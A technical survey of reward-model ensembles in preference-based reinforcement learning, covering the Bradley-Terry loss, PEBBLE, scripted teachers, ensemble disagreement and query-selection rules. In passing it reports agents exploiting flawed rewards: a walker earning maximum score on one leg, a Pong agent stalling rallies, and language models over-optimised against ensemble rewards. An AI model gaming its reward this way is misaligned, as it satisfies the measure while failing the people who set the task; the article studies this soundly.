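# Reward-Model Ensembles for Choosing Queries and Guiding Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

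## How a policy is trained from comparisons

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains a robot, or any other agent that acts step by step, when people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it. A person watches two short clips of the agent and picks the better one. A neural network learns from many such choices to give every situation a numerical reward, and the agent then learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) showed that this works with deep neural networks on simulated robots and Atari games, and most later systems keep its structure.

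Human answers are slow and expensive to collect compared with simulated practice, so much of the later research is about learning more from each answer. A popular method is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as a sign that the answers so far leave the reward uncertain. The evidence is mixed on whether choosing clips this way works better than choosing them at random, partly because of how the training loop works.

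### The training loop

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state at each time step (for a simulated walking robot, its joint angles and velocities) and takes an action, such as applying torques to the joints. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. A trajectory is the resulting run of states and actions, and the return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

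$$R_t = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

A hand-written reward can go wrong in ways its designer did not foresee. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a standard benchmark's reward, and it earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. When they trained a walker with 200 human comparisons instead, it used both legs.

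Preference-based training replaces the hand-written reward with a learned one, in a repeating cycle:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and the algorithm stores each step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience.
2. The algorithm cuts segments, short clips of consecutive states and actions, out of the stored trajectories and puts them in pairs. Each pair is a query.
3. A teacher looks at each pair and picks the better segment.
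4. The reward model, a neural network that predicts a reward for each state and action, trains on all the answers collected so far.
5. The policy trains on the predicted reward, and the cycle starts again.

Queries usually go to the teacher in batches called feedback sessions. The designer sets how many queries each session contains and how many steps the agent practices between sessions. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), in which a vision-language model makes the comparisons for a simulated robot arm, still describes the procedure this way.

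Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors clips one to two seconds long and told them to "select the one in which better things happen". The contractors could also call a tie, or press a "can't tell" button, which made the algorithm discard the pair. The reward model learned more per answer from longer clips but less per frame, and people struggled to work out what was happening in very short ones.

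The cycle has to repeat throughout training because the policy keeps changing. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the answers at the start, the reward model captured only part of the task because its training data lacked the situations a better policy reaches. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without learning to score, which produced very long rallies.

### From answers to a reward

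The teacher judges whole segments, while the policy needs a reward at every step. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for estimating scores from paired comparisons, connects the two. It takes the predicted rewards $\hat r$ along each segment, adds them up, and turns the two sums into the probability that the teacher prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$:

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(s^0_t, a^0_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(s^1_t, a^1_t)}$$

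Suppose the sums are 3 for one segment and 2 for the other. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, the first segment is preferred with probability 20.1 / 27.5, or about 0.73. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference between the sums. A difference of zero gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Chess ratings similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

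The reward model trains by minimising the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of answered queries:

$$L = -\sum_{(\sigma^0, \sigma^1, y) \in \mathcal{D}} \left( y_0 \log P[\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1] + y_1 \log P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] \right)$$

Here $y$ puts a weight of 1 on the segment the teacher chose, or 0.5 on each for a tie. In the example, if the teacher picks the segment with the sum of 3, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the teacher picks the other one, the loss is about 1.31. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap between the sums is the difference between the predicted probability and the actual answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. An answer that the model already predicts with near certainty therefore hardly changes the model, which is the basic argument for choosing queries with care. But an accidental wrong answer on an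 easy pair changes the model as much as an equally unexpected correct answer would, in the wrong direction.

Christiano and colleagues guarded against such mistakes by assuming that the teacher answers at random 10% of the time. This caps any predicted preference at 0.95, however large the gap, and lowers the 0.73 in the example to 0.71.

The formula also assumes that people compare segments by the total reward inside them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) compares this assumption with one based on regret, under which people prefer the segment that departs less from the best available behaviour. In its experiment, people were trained to answer by one rule or the other before they labelled 50 pairs in a grid-world delivery task. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), which works with real robots, points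 out that "which is better?" has no clear answer when one clip is faster and the other safer, or when the two segments come from different stages of a task. The loss treats all of this as noise in $y$.

### Why labels are scarce, and where uncertainty enters

Contractors in the 2017 experiments took three to five seconds to answer an average query, and a full run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They judged less than 1% of the agent's experience. Even so, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost more than the computing for an Atari run, about $36 at the US minimum wage compared with about $25.

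Harder tasks need more queries. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ran the PEBBLE algorithm with 1,000 to 30,000 queries to find the smallest number that gave a success rate above 50% on each of eight robot-arm tasks. At three to five seconds per answer, a person would need 25 to 42 hours to answer 30,000 queries for one run on one task. Using a vision-language model as the teacher also takes time and money. Ghosh and colleagues report about five seconds per query, plus fees, with Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes the need for frequent human queries as a significant bottleneck on physical robots.

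Researchers therefore compare methods at a fixed feedback budget, the total number of queries the teacher will answer during training. A method is better if it reaches a higher return with the same number of queries, or the same return with fewer.

With the budget fixed, the algorithm can use uncertainty about the reward both to choose pairs and to guide the policy's exploration. It can draw pairs at random from the buffer, or it can look for pairs on which the reward model's predictions are uncertain. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Shu and colleagues, 2022) gives the policy a bonus for visiting states whose reward is uncertain, so that the buffer comes to hold experience that is useful to ask about. An ensemble, meaning several reward models trained on the same task, provides the measure of uncertainty for this bonus and for one common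 way of choosing pairs.

### PEBBLE, the usual base algorithm

Most later experiments on simulated robots start from PEBBLE, which changed the 2017 method in three ways.

The first change concerns the opening phase. An untrained policy twitches at random, its clips all look much alike, and a teacher can say little of use about them. PEBBLE therefore spends its first 10,000 steps without any teacher. During this time the policy earns a reward for reaching states unlike those already in the buffer:

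$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^k \rVert$$

where $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th nearest stored state. Maximising this quantity raises an estimate of the entropy of the visited states, a measure of how widely and evenly the visits spread. When the first feedback session arrives, the buffer already holds varied behaviour. This bears on every later comparison of query rules, because a random draw from a varied buffer is probably a much better draw than one from a buffer full of twitching.

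PEBBLE also replaces the on-policy algorithms that Christiano and colleagues used with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's recent experience and then discard it. They work well when the reward keeps changing, but they need a great deal of experience. SAC learns from random batches of the whole replay buffer, including old experience. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return that follows each state and action. It then shifts the policy towards actions with high predicted returns while keeping some randomness in its behaviour.

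Each step in the replay buffer is stored with the reward predicted when the policy took it. After several feedback sessions, the buffer would therefore mix the outputs of several reward models, and the critic would train on contradictory rewards. To prevent this, PEBBLE recomputes the reward of every stored step after each update of the reward model. This relabeling takes some computation but no new environment steps or human feedback.

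On the locomotion tasks, Lee and colleagues used segments of 50 steps and held a session every 20,000 steps, or roughly every 20 episodes. The Walker robot's budget of 1,400 queries allowed 140 per session. On three tasks, with that budget and a script as the teacher, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward. A version of the 2017 method, rebuilt on a newer on-policy algorithm, PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward even with 2,100 queries. On the four-legged Quadruped, relabelling brought a large gain and pre-training added to it. Pre-training also helped the older method on two of the three tasks, so not all of PEBBLE's advantage depends on the off-policy learner.

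PEBBLE is still in regular use. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), for example, studies learning from several teachers of uneven reliability and runs its experiments inside the PEBBLE loop, with budgets of 500 to 5,000 comparisons on Walker.

### Scripted teachers

The PEBBLE results average ten runs per method, so at 1,400 queries a run, a single learning curve takes 14,000 answers. Few laboratories could pay people to answer that many queries for every method and task, so researchers mostly use a scripted teacher instead. The script adds up the true reward, which the agent never sees, over each segment and picks the segment with the larger sum. The true reward also lets experimenters measure how well the trained policy performs.

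People are less consistent than that. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around a scripted teacher with five adjustable faults.

| Teacher | What the script does | Setting in B-Pref |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | Draws its answer from the Bradley-Terry probability, computed on the true reward multiplied by a rationality constant β | β = 1 |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip: a reward $k$ steps before the end counts $\gamma^k$ | γ = 0.9 |
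| Skip | Discards the query if neither segment's reward reaches a threshold | A tenth of what the current policy earns, on average, over a segment of that length |
| Equal | Declares a tie if the two sums differ by less than a threshold | The same threshold |
| Mistake | Gives the correct answer, then flips it at random | 10% of answers |

For a 50-step clip, the myopic teacher gives the first step less than 1% of the weight of the last. The stochastic teacher errs more often when the two clips' true reward sums are close. It errs 27% of the time when the sums differ by 1, and less than 1% of the time when they differ by 5. The mistaken teacher errs 10% of the time in both cases.

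B-Pref divides each method's return by that of the same learner trained on the true reward, or uses success rate for the robot-arm tasks. Wrong answers hurt performance most, and PEBBLE and the older on-policy method often did poorly with the stochastic and mistaken teachers. Skipped queries and ties did far less harm, and on Quadruped they led to better results than perfect answers did. Lee and colleagues tested one fault at a time, whereas a real person may have several at once. The five types remain a common test of robustness, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to a setting where the teacher approves or rejects single clips.

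None of the five faults depends on any feature of the clips other than their reward. When errors depend on other features, the share of wrong answers is a poor guide to the harm they do. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated teachers with such errors, for instance ones that err because two clips are nearly alike. They tested these teachers on RIME, a method built to filter out wrong labels. With 10% of labels wrong, these errors produced a worse policy than random flips did in 83% of the cases on three locomotion tasks. By contrast, on a simple pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model gave the wrong answer on 46% of pairs and still trained a usable policy, while random flips at the same rate ruined training. Most of the model's errors fell on pairs of near-identical images, where a wrong answer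 does little harm.

Few studies directly compare human answers with scripted ones, and those comparisons are small. In the 2017 robotics experiments, human answers ranged from half as efficient as scripted ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they did better, apparently because the contractors were told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. Each of those human results comes from a single run. *PAWS* (2026), which trains policies on a fixed set of clips, collected 50 comparisons from each of ten people on two robot-arm tasks. A version of its own method came first on both tasks with either kind of label. The best success rate on Button Press was 82% with scripted labels and 57% with human ones, while on Door Open it was 70% with scripted labels and 86% with human ones. The success rate of a baseline that only imitates recorded behaviour changed in the same directions,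 so the change of teacher may not fully explain these differences.

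## Reward ensembles and what their disagreement measures

The members of a reward ensemble learn from the same teacher's answers, but each is trained with some random variation. Their predictions should be similar where those answers determine the reward and can differ elsewhere.

An algorithm can measure this difference as the standard deviation of the members' predicted rewards for one state and action, or as the variance of their predicted probabilities that one clip is preferred to another. These two measures can give quite different results for the same ensemble.

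### Two ways to build one

Christiano and colleagues trained three predictors, each on a bootstrap sample of the teacher's answers. If the teacher has answered 700 queries, the algorithm draws 700 answers at random with replacement for each predictor, so some answers appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a given answer is never drawn is (1 − 1/700)^700, or about 1/e (37%), so each predictor would train on about 440 different answers. A fraction 1/e of the data, presumably the answers not drawn, serves as each predictor's validation set. The algorithm uses this set to tune a penalty on large weights, keeping the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. It then normalises each predictor's output separately and averages the three to get the reward for the policy.

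RUNE, the exploration method of Liang and colleagues, also trains three networks, but all three learn from the same answers. They differ only in their random starting weights and the random batches used at each training step. A tanh function at the output keeps every predicted reward between −1 and 1. The policy's reward is the mean of the three predictions plus a bonus based on their standard deviation.

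Resampling shows how much a prediction depends on a few answers. If only two of the 700 queries show a gripper touching a door handle, each predictor has a 14% chance of missing both. A predictor that missed them will probably value touching the handle differently from one that saw them. The drawback of resampling is that each predictor learns from fewer distinct answers.

Random starting weights also produce variety, because many settings of the weights fit the same answers and training from different starts ends at different settings. The resulting reward functions match on the labelled clips but can differ on other clips. Random batches add variety too, though probably less, by changing the path that training takes.

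The limited evidence suggests that resampling is optional. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) reports that different random seeds alone gave a sufficiently diverse set of reward networks. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) reports that, in language models, resampling improved the uncertainty estimates slightly on average, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

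### What comparisons leave undetermined

Both recipes adjust the members' outputs, one by normalising them and the other by bounding them. The reason is that the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the gap between the two segments' reward sums, $S_1$ and $S_0$. Suppose a member adds a constant $c$ to its reward at every step. In a query with two segments of $L$ steps, each sum grows by $cL$, which cancels:

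$$(S_1 + cL) - (S_0 + cL) = S_1 - S_0$$

The two versions give the same predicted preference and the same loss for every possible query, so no number of answers can distinguish them. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a planning method for simulated robot arms, describes such reward functions as an equivalence class and treats learning as the search for any member of the class that contains the true reward.

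The constant cancels only when the segments have equal length. If one segment had 50 steps and the other 40, adding 0.1 to the reward at every step would change the difference between the sums by 1, enough to raise the predicted probability that the longer segment is preferred from 0.5 to 0.73.

Members can therefore differ in reward at every state and still agree on every query. If they differ only by a constant, the standard deviation is the same everywhere and just adds a fixed amount to each step. Constants become a problem when there is also real disagreement. In the following example, three members have offsets of −1, 0 and +1.

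| State | Rewards without offsets | Standard deviation | Rewards with offsets | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.82 |
| B | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.41 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.41 |
| C | 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.41 | −1, 0.5, 2 | 1.22 |

Apart from the offsets, the members agree about state A, yet it now looks twice as uncertain as state B. States B and C were equally uncertain but now differ by a factor of three in apparent uncertainty. The offsets don't affect the variance of the predicted preferences, because they cancel before the algorithm computes it. They can therefore distort an exploration bonus based on the spread of rewards, but not disagreement sampling.

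The scale of the reward is also partly undetermined. Doubling every reward turns a gap of 1 between two clips into a gap of 2, which raises the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the higher-reward clip from 0.73 to 0.88. If the teacher sometimes errs, its answers show which probability is closer to the truth. With a perfect scripted teacher, once a member ranks every labelled pair correctly, scaling up its rewards always lowers its loss. The scale then depends on how long training lasts and how strongly it penalises large weights, and two members can rank all clips identically but give them rewards of different sizes.

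Normalising each member's rewards over a common set of states solves both problems. Subtracting the mean removes the offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Christiano and colleagues also normalised the averaged reward to zero mean and constant standard deviation before training the policy, noting that the position of the rewards is underdetermined. Bounding the outputs helps less. With outputs between −1 and 1, two members can differ by at most 2 at any step, and a member whose rewards already run from −0.9 to 0.9 has little room to shift. But if a member uses only a small part of the range, its rewards can still be shifted anywhere within it.

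The problem is worse for language models, because teachers compare only responses to the same prompt. Each ensemble member can then have a different constant for every prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?*. They add a loss term, the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair, which pulls the pair's mean reward towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates in language reward models, uses the same kind of term. Robot queries, by contrast, usually pair clips from across the buffer, which ties the clips' rewards to a common level.

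### When the members agree on a coin flip

Suppose an ensemble of three reward models predicts the probability that the teacher will prefer the first of two clips. When both clips show a robot walking equally well, all three members predict 0.5. On another query, they predict 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. The average is 0.5 both times, so a single model that output the average could not distinguish the two cases. The second query is more informative because either answer would contradict at least one member's prediction, whereas the members already agree that both answers to the first are equally likely.

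The uncertainty about the walking clips is aleatoric. It comes from noise in the answers, and more labels cannot remove it. The disagreement on the other query is epistemic: it comes from a lack of data, and more labels can reduce it. For $K$ members with predictions $p_k$ and average $\bar p$, the variance of the answer (counted as 1 or 0) splits exactly into these two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k(1-p_k) + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k - \bar p)^2$$

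The first term on the right is the noise the members predict on average, and the second is their disagreement. The total is 0.25 for both queries, but it is all noise for the walking clips and about 0.115 noise and 0.135 disagreement for the other query.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the distinction with a coin. After many tosses with equal numbers of heads and tails, an observer is nearly certain that the coin is fair but still can't predict the next toss. They argue that exploration should depend on uncertainty about the coin's bias, not on the randomness of the toss.

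How well disagreement separates uncertainty due to limited data from uncertainty due to noise depends on the ensemble's members. Noisy answers can make them disagree, especially if each one trains on a different resample and fits different mistakes. More labels would reduce this disagreement too, but slowly. Nabail and colleagues regard plain ensemble disagreement as a mixture of both kinds of uncertainty. For their reward models they instead use the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which is the entropy of the members' pooled predictions minus the average entropy of their separate predictions, so noise that every member predicts cancels out. They kept plain disagreement for the networks that predict the robot's movements and returns, and found that it worked well enough.

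### Why members can agree and be wrong

The members can agree on a wrong prediction because they usually have the same architecture, the same inputs and mostly the same answers, so they may extrapolate in the same way. For example, if every labelled clip shows a robot arm doing better the higher it lifts an object, all three members may predict that lifting it out of the camera's view is better still, since no resample of the data contains a counterexample.

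Osband and colleagues criticized bootstrapped ensembles in ordinary reinforcement learning because resampling only produces uncertainty already present in the data. If an agent has seen only zero rewards, every resample also contains only zeros, and all the members may learn to predict zero even in places the agent has never visited.

Osband and colleagues' remedy is to give each member a second network with fixed random weights, called a randomised prior function. The member's prediction is the sum of its trainable network and its prior, and training fits this sum to the data. Suppose the training target at some state is 1 and a member's prior outputs 3 there. The trainable network learns to output −2. At a state far from the data, the prior might output −2 in one member and 4 in another, and the trainable networks are not trained to cancel these values. So the members agree where there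 are data and tend to differ where there are none. Osband and colleagues proved that, for linear models with Gaussian noise, a version of this procedure draws exact samples from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution of beliefs that follows from a prior and the data.

They tested it on a task where the agent falls one row at a time through a square grid and must move right at every step, with a small penalty each time, to earn a reward of 1 at the end. With random exploration, the number of attempts needed doubles with each extra row. Ensembles of 20 networks with priors learned the task on grids of up to 60 rows, and their learning time grew roughly with the cube of the grid's size. Plain bootstrapped ensembles failed on the larger grids, as did ensembles penalized for moving away from their random starting weights. This penalty is a way to preserve variety with less computation, and *RewardUQ*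 includes it in its own ensembles. On a task where the agent had to swing up a hanging pole and balance it, only the ensemble with priors ever earned a positive reward.

These networks predicted returns from observed rewards, so the results do not show how much priors would help a reward model trained on comparisons. Training on comparisons would also leave each member with an arbitrary offset, because a random prior has its own average level and the answers do not push the trainable network to cancel it. An algorithm that measures the spread of the members' rewards would have to normalise them first.

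Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026) build on the idea in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*. They train each network in an ensemble to match a fixed random function and treat the largest remaining error as a sign of novelty. They note that bootstrapped ensembles with priors seem to need many members to work well.

### An early test on language models

Gleave and Irving (2022) tested directly whether disagreement correlates with error, using human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. Each ensemble member started as a copy of the same pre-trained language model, with 417 million parameters in the main experiments, and a new random final layer. They then trained the whole network on the comparisons. For each member, a coin flip gave every comparison a weight of 2 or 0, so each member learned from about half the data.

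In the first experiment, the algorithm repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and requested a human label for the one that scored highest, up to 4,096 labels in all. Gleave and Irving tested three scoring rules: disagreement sampling; a rule that picks the comparison whose predicted preference is closest to 50/50; and Thompson sampling, which picks an ensemble member at random and follows its reward predictions. Over five runs, none was significantly more accurate than choosing comparisons at random.

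This could have happened because the uncertainty estimates were bad, because the selection rules used them badly, or because all the comparisons were about equally useful. To test the estimates, Gleave and Irving trained one model on the full set of human labels and used it in place of people to answer the comparisons. They then knew the exact probability of every answer and could compute each ensemble's true error. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation in error. The averaged predictions were well calibrated, so predictions of 70% came true about 70% of the time. The ensemble therefore estimated the overall noise in the answers fairly well, but its disagreement only weakly indicated which predictions were wrong.

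Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pre-training had left the ensemble members too similar. All members started from the same weights except in the final layer, and fine-tuning on a small dataset changed them little. Fine-tuning is efficient because the model stays close to its pre-trained state, so they expected a trade-off between efficiency and the variety an ensemble needs. They also cautioned that they had studied only one task, on which choosing queries at random may be unusually hard to beat.

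Eisenstein and colleagues later tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that reward models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model are too similar. They pre-trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. The 25 reward models per task and size were almost equally accurate on data similar to their training data. They disagreed more on responses selected for high predicted reward, and models from different pre-training runs disagreed more than models that shared one. On both tasks trained on human comparisons, two models from different pre-training runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. These results support Gleave and Irving's explanation, but the members of these more varied ensembles still shared some errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained language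 models to raise the ensemble's reward, the summarisers tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and the assistants overused formulaic answers.

The reward networks in RUNE start from separate random weights, so they avoid this source of similarity. They still share their answers, inputs and architecture.

### Other ways to get several reward models

Training and storing an ensemble of five models takes about five times the compute and storage of a single model. Other methods train one network and then generate variations of it, though this does not always save time. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compares four of these methods with an ensemble on fixed robot datasets, using the following settings.

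| Method | Reward models sampled | What varies between samples | Work after each new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 5 | All weights | Train every network on all answers |
| Dropout | 100 | Which units are switched off | Train one network on all answers |
| Laplace approximation | 100 | All weights | Train one network on all answers, then measure the curvature of the loss |
| Last-layer sampling | 100 | Weights of the last layer | Run 520 sampling steps using all answers |
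| Subspace Kalman filter | 100 | Position along 200 directions in weight space | Update once, using only the newest answer |

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step. If it stays on during prediction, each pass through the network gives a slightly different reward. Shin and colleagues used a dropout rate of 30% and kept dropout on during prediction in the last layer only. The method takes little compute, but the spread of its predictions is a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as evidence accumulates. Osband and colleagues proved that with a fixed dropout rate, training on many copies of the same dataset gives the same spread as training on one.

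The Laplace approximation starts from the trained weights and measures how steeply the loss rises in each direction around them. It then draws new weights from a Gaussian distribution that is narrow where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is nearly flat, because the answers do not constrain the weights in flat directions. The method is hard to scale because its curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight. A small reward network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters, so the full matrix has about 29 million entries. Larger networks need further approximations, such as treating only some of the weights as uncertain.

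Last-layer sampling fixes all the earlier layers after ordinary training, which leaves only 65 parameters in the same small network. A Markov chain Monte Carlo algorithm then samples values of these parameters in proportion to their probability given the answers. This can approximate the true distribution closely, but it takes hundreds of steps after every answer. In Zhou and Biyik's tests, both this method and the Laplace approximation took several times as long as the ensemble. A Gaussian approximation of the last layer avoids sampling. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) reports that it takes one pass through the network plus a matrix multiplication whose computation grows with the square of the layer's width.

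Zhou and Biyik's own method uses a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Here the filter tracks the network's weights and treats each answer as a measurement. The method first trains a network briefly on eight answers and saves 200 snapshots of its weights. From these it computes 200 directions in which the weights tend to move, then varies the weights only along those directions, so the uncertainty fits in a 200-by-200 matrix. After each answer, the filter compares the predicted preference with the actual one, shifts its estimate of the weights and narrows the uncertainty. It does not revisit old answers, which helps make it the fastest of the five methods. However, Zhou and Biyik found it sensitive to the noise levels the designer sets in advance. It also represents uncertainty with a single Gaussian, which has only one peak, so it cannot represent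 two rival explanations of the answers, as separately trained networks sometimes can.

Language-model researchers often reduce the computation ensembles need by sharing most of the network. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), all members are small output layers on one language model with about two billion parameters. The output layers have 20,480 trainable parameters in total, and a single pass computes every member's reward. The members still gave different rewards to the same responses. But they differ only in how they weight a common set of features, as is also true of last-layer sampling. If those features leave out something that matters to the teacher, no member can account for it, and their disagreement won't reveal the omission. Robots that learn from camera images may face the same limit, since some reward models, such as Zhou and Biyik's, take the output of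 a pre-trained image network as input.

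## Rules for scoring and selecting pairs of clips

An ensemble makes several predictions for every pair of clips the algorithm could show the teacher. A selection rule turns these predictions into a score for each pair, and the algorithm shows the teacher the highest-scoring pairs. Several rules are in use, and they can rank the same pairs quite differently.

### Drawing and filtering candidates

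A replay buffer holds too many pairs to score them all. One million steps in episodes of 1,000 steps contain 951,000 different 50-step segments, which form about 450 billion pairs. Algorithms therefore work from a random sample:

1. Draw a pool of candidate pairs at random from the buffer.
2. Run every ensemble member on both clips of each pair to get its predicted preference.
3. Combine the members' predictions for each pair into one score.
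4. Send the highest-scoring pairs to the teacher and discard the rest.

Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for every pair they showed. At that ratio, a PEBBLE session of 140 queries on the Walker robot needs 1,400 candidates. Each candidate contains 100 steps, so the three reward models in the ensemble make 420,000 predictions in total. Training the policy takes much more computation. If the learner trains on one batch of 1,024 stored steps for each new step in the environment, it processes about 20 million stored steps between sessions.

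The pool can also be much larger. Shin and colleagues point out that a graphics processor can score many candidates in parallel, and that the search can stop at any time and return the best pair so far. Zhou and Biyik used a pool of 150,000 pairs and chose 60 of them one at a time. A run of their Kalman filter method took about 12 minutes with active selection and about 10 with random selection.

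The scores are of little use until the ensemble has had some training, so the first queries are often chosen at random. Shin and colleagues began with five random pairs on simple maze tasks and 50 on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

A selection rule can only choose pairs that are in the pool, so a larger pool helps when the behaviour of interest is rare. Suppose one pair in 10,000 shows a gripper touching a door handle. A pool of 1,400 pairs has a 13% chance of including at least one such pair, while a pool of 150,000 would include about 15. But if the robot has never touched the handle, no pool will contain such a pair, however large, and the robot has to explore to produce one.

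### The ideal score

The best query is the one whose answer would most improve the final policy. The size of this improvement is called the expected value of information. Let $V(\pi, \theta)$ be the return of policy $\pi$ if $\theta$ is the true reward function, and let $y$ be the teacher's answer to query $q$. Then:

$$\text{VOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}_y\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid y}\, V(\pi, \theta)\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\theta\, V(\pi, \theta)$$

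For each possible answer, the formula calculates the expected return of the best policy the algorithm could choose after receiving it, then averages these returns over the possible answers. It then subtracts the expected return of the best policy the algorithm could choose now.

For example, suppose a legged robot can either run or hop, and two reward functions are equally likely. One gives running a return of 10 and hopping a return of 4. The other gives running 2 and hopping 8. Without more information, both policies have an expected return of 6. If an answer reveals the true reward function, the robot can choose the better policy and get a return of 10 or 8, which averages 9, so the answer raises the expected return by 3.

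Now suppose the two reward functions differ only in how heavily they penalise lying on the back, which the robot does neither when running nor when hopping. An answer could fully determine which function is correct and still be useless, because the robot would behave the same way under either one.

Calculating the value of information for a neural network would mean retraining the reward model and the policy for each possible answer to each candidate pair. A pool of 1,400 pairs would need 2,800 training runs before a single feedback session. The calculation would still ignore how one answer affects the usefulness of later queries. Christiano and colleagues named the value of information as the ideal but left it to future work, calling their own rule "a crude approximation". In B-Pref, Lee and colleagues also describe finding the optimal queries as computationally intractable.

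### Query selection before deep networks

Earlier researchers could stay closer to the ideal because their models were small. In *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), a robot demonstrates one trajectory at a time, and an expert compares it with the best trajectory so far. The algorithm groups the robot's sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes each trajectory by the fraction of time it spends in each cluster. The trajectory's utility is a weighted sum of these fractions, so the algorithm learns only one weight per cluster.

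To choose the next demonstration, Akrour and colleagues started from a criterion used in recommender systems, the expected utility of selection. It measures how good the winner of the comparison is likely to be. For a candidate $x$, the best trajectory so far $x^*$, and a utility $J_w$ with uncertain weights $w$:

$$\text{EUS}(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\max\left(J_w(x),\, J_w(x^*)\right)\right]$$

Suppose $x^*$ has a utility of 5 under all plausible weights. A safe candidate with a utility of 6 under all of them scores 6. A risky candidate has a utility of 10 under half of the plausible weights and 0 under the other half. Its average utility is only 5, but it scores 7.5 because the robot keeps $x^*$ if the expert rejects the candidate. The criterion therefore favours trajectories that might be much better than the current best, whereas a rule based only on uncertainty would be just as likely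 to pick ones that might be much worse.

Akrour and colleagues used an approximation of the criterion because they could not use it directly. Averaging over all plausible weights becomes difficult in large continuous spaces. The algorithm also searches over a policy's parameters, while the utility depends on the policy's behaviour, and a small change to a neural network's parameters can change that behaviour completely. With the approximation, a couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on two simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill and planning cancer treatment.

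Also in 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, asked the teacher to compare pairs of short clips instead. They assumed the teacher has a target policy in mind and prefers the clip closer to what this policy would do. The learner keeps a probability distribution over the target policy's parameters and samples from it with a Markov chain method. This was practical because the policies had only 12 to 100 parameters.

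Wilson and colleagues proposed two selection rules. One, query by disagreement, picks a starting state, samples two policies from the distribution and runs both from that state in a simulator. If the resulting clips differ by more than a threshold, the teacher compares them. Otherwise the algorithm tries another starting state. Clips that differ clearly are easier for a person to judge.

Their other rule, expected belief change, generates a set of candidate pairs and scores each by how far the answer would move the distribution on average. With $\mathcal{D}$ for the answers so far:

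$$\text{EBC}(q) = \sum_y P(y) \int \left| P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) - P(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}, q, y) \right| d\theta$$

If equally weighted models approximate the distribution, this formula simplifies to twice the average absolute difference between each model's predicted preference and the models' mean prediction. Disagreement sampling in later work is closely related but uses the squared difference.

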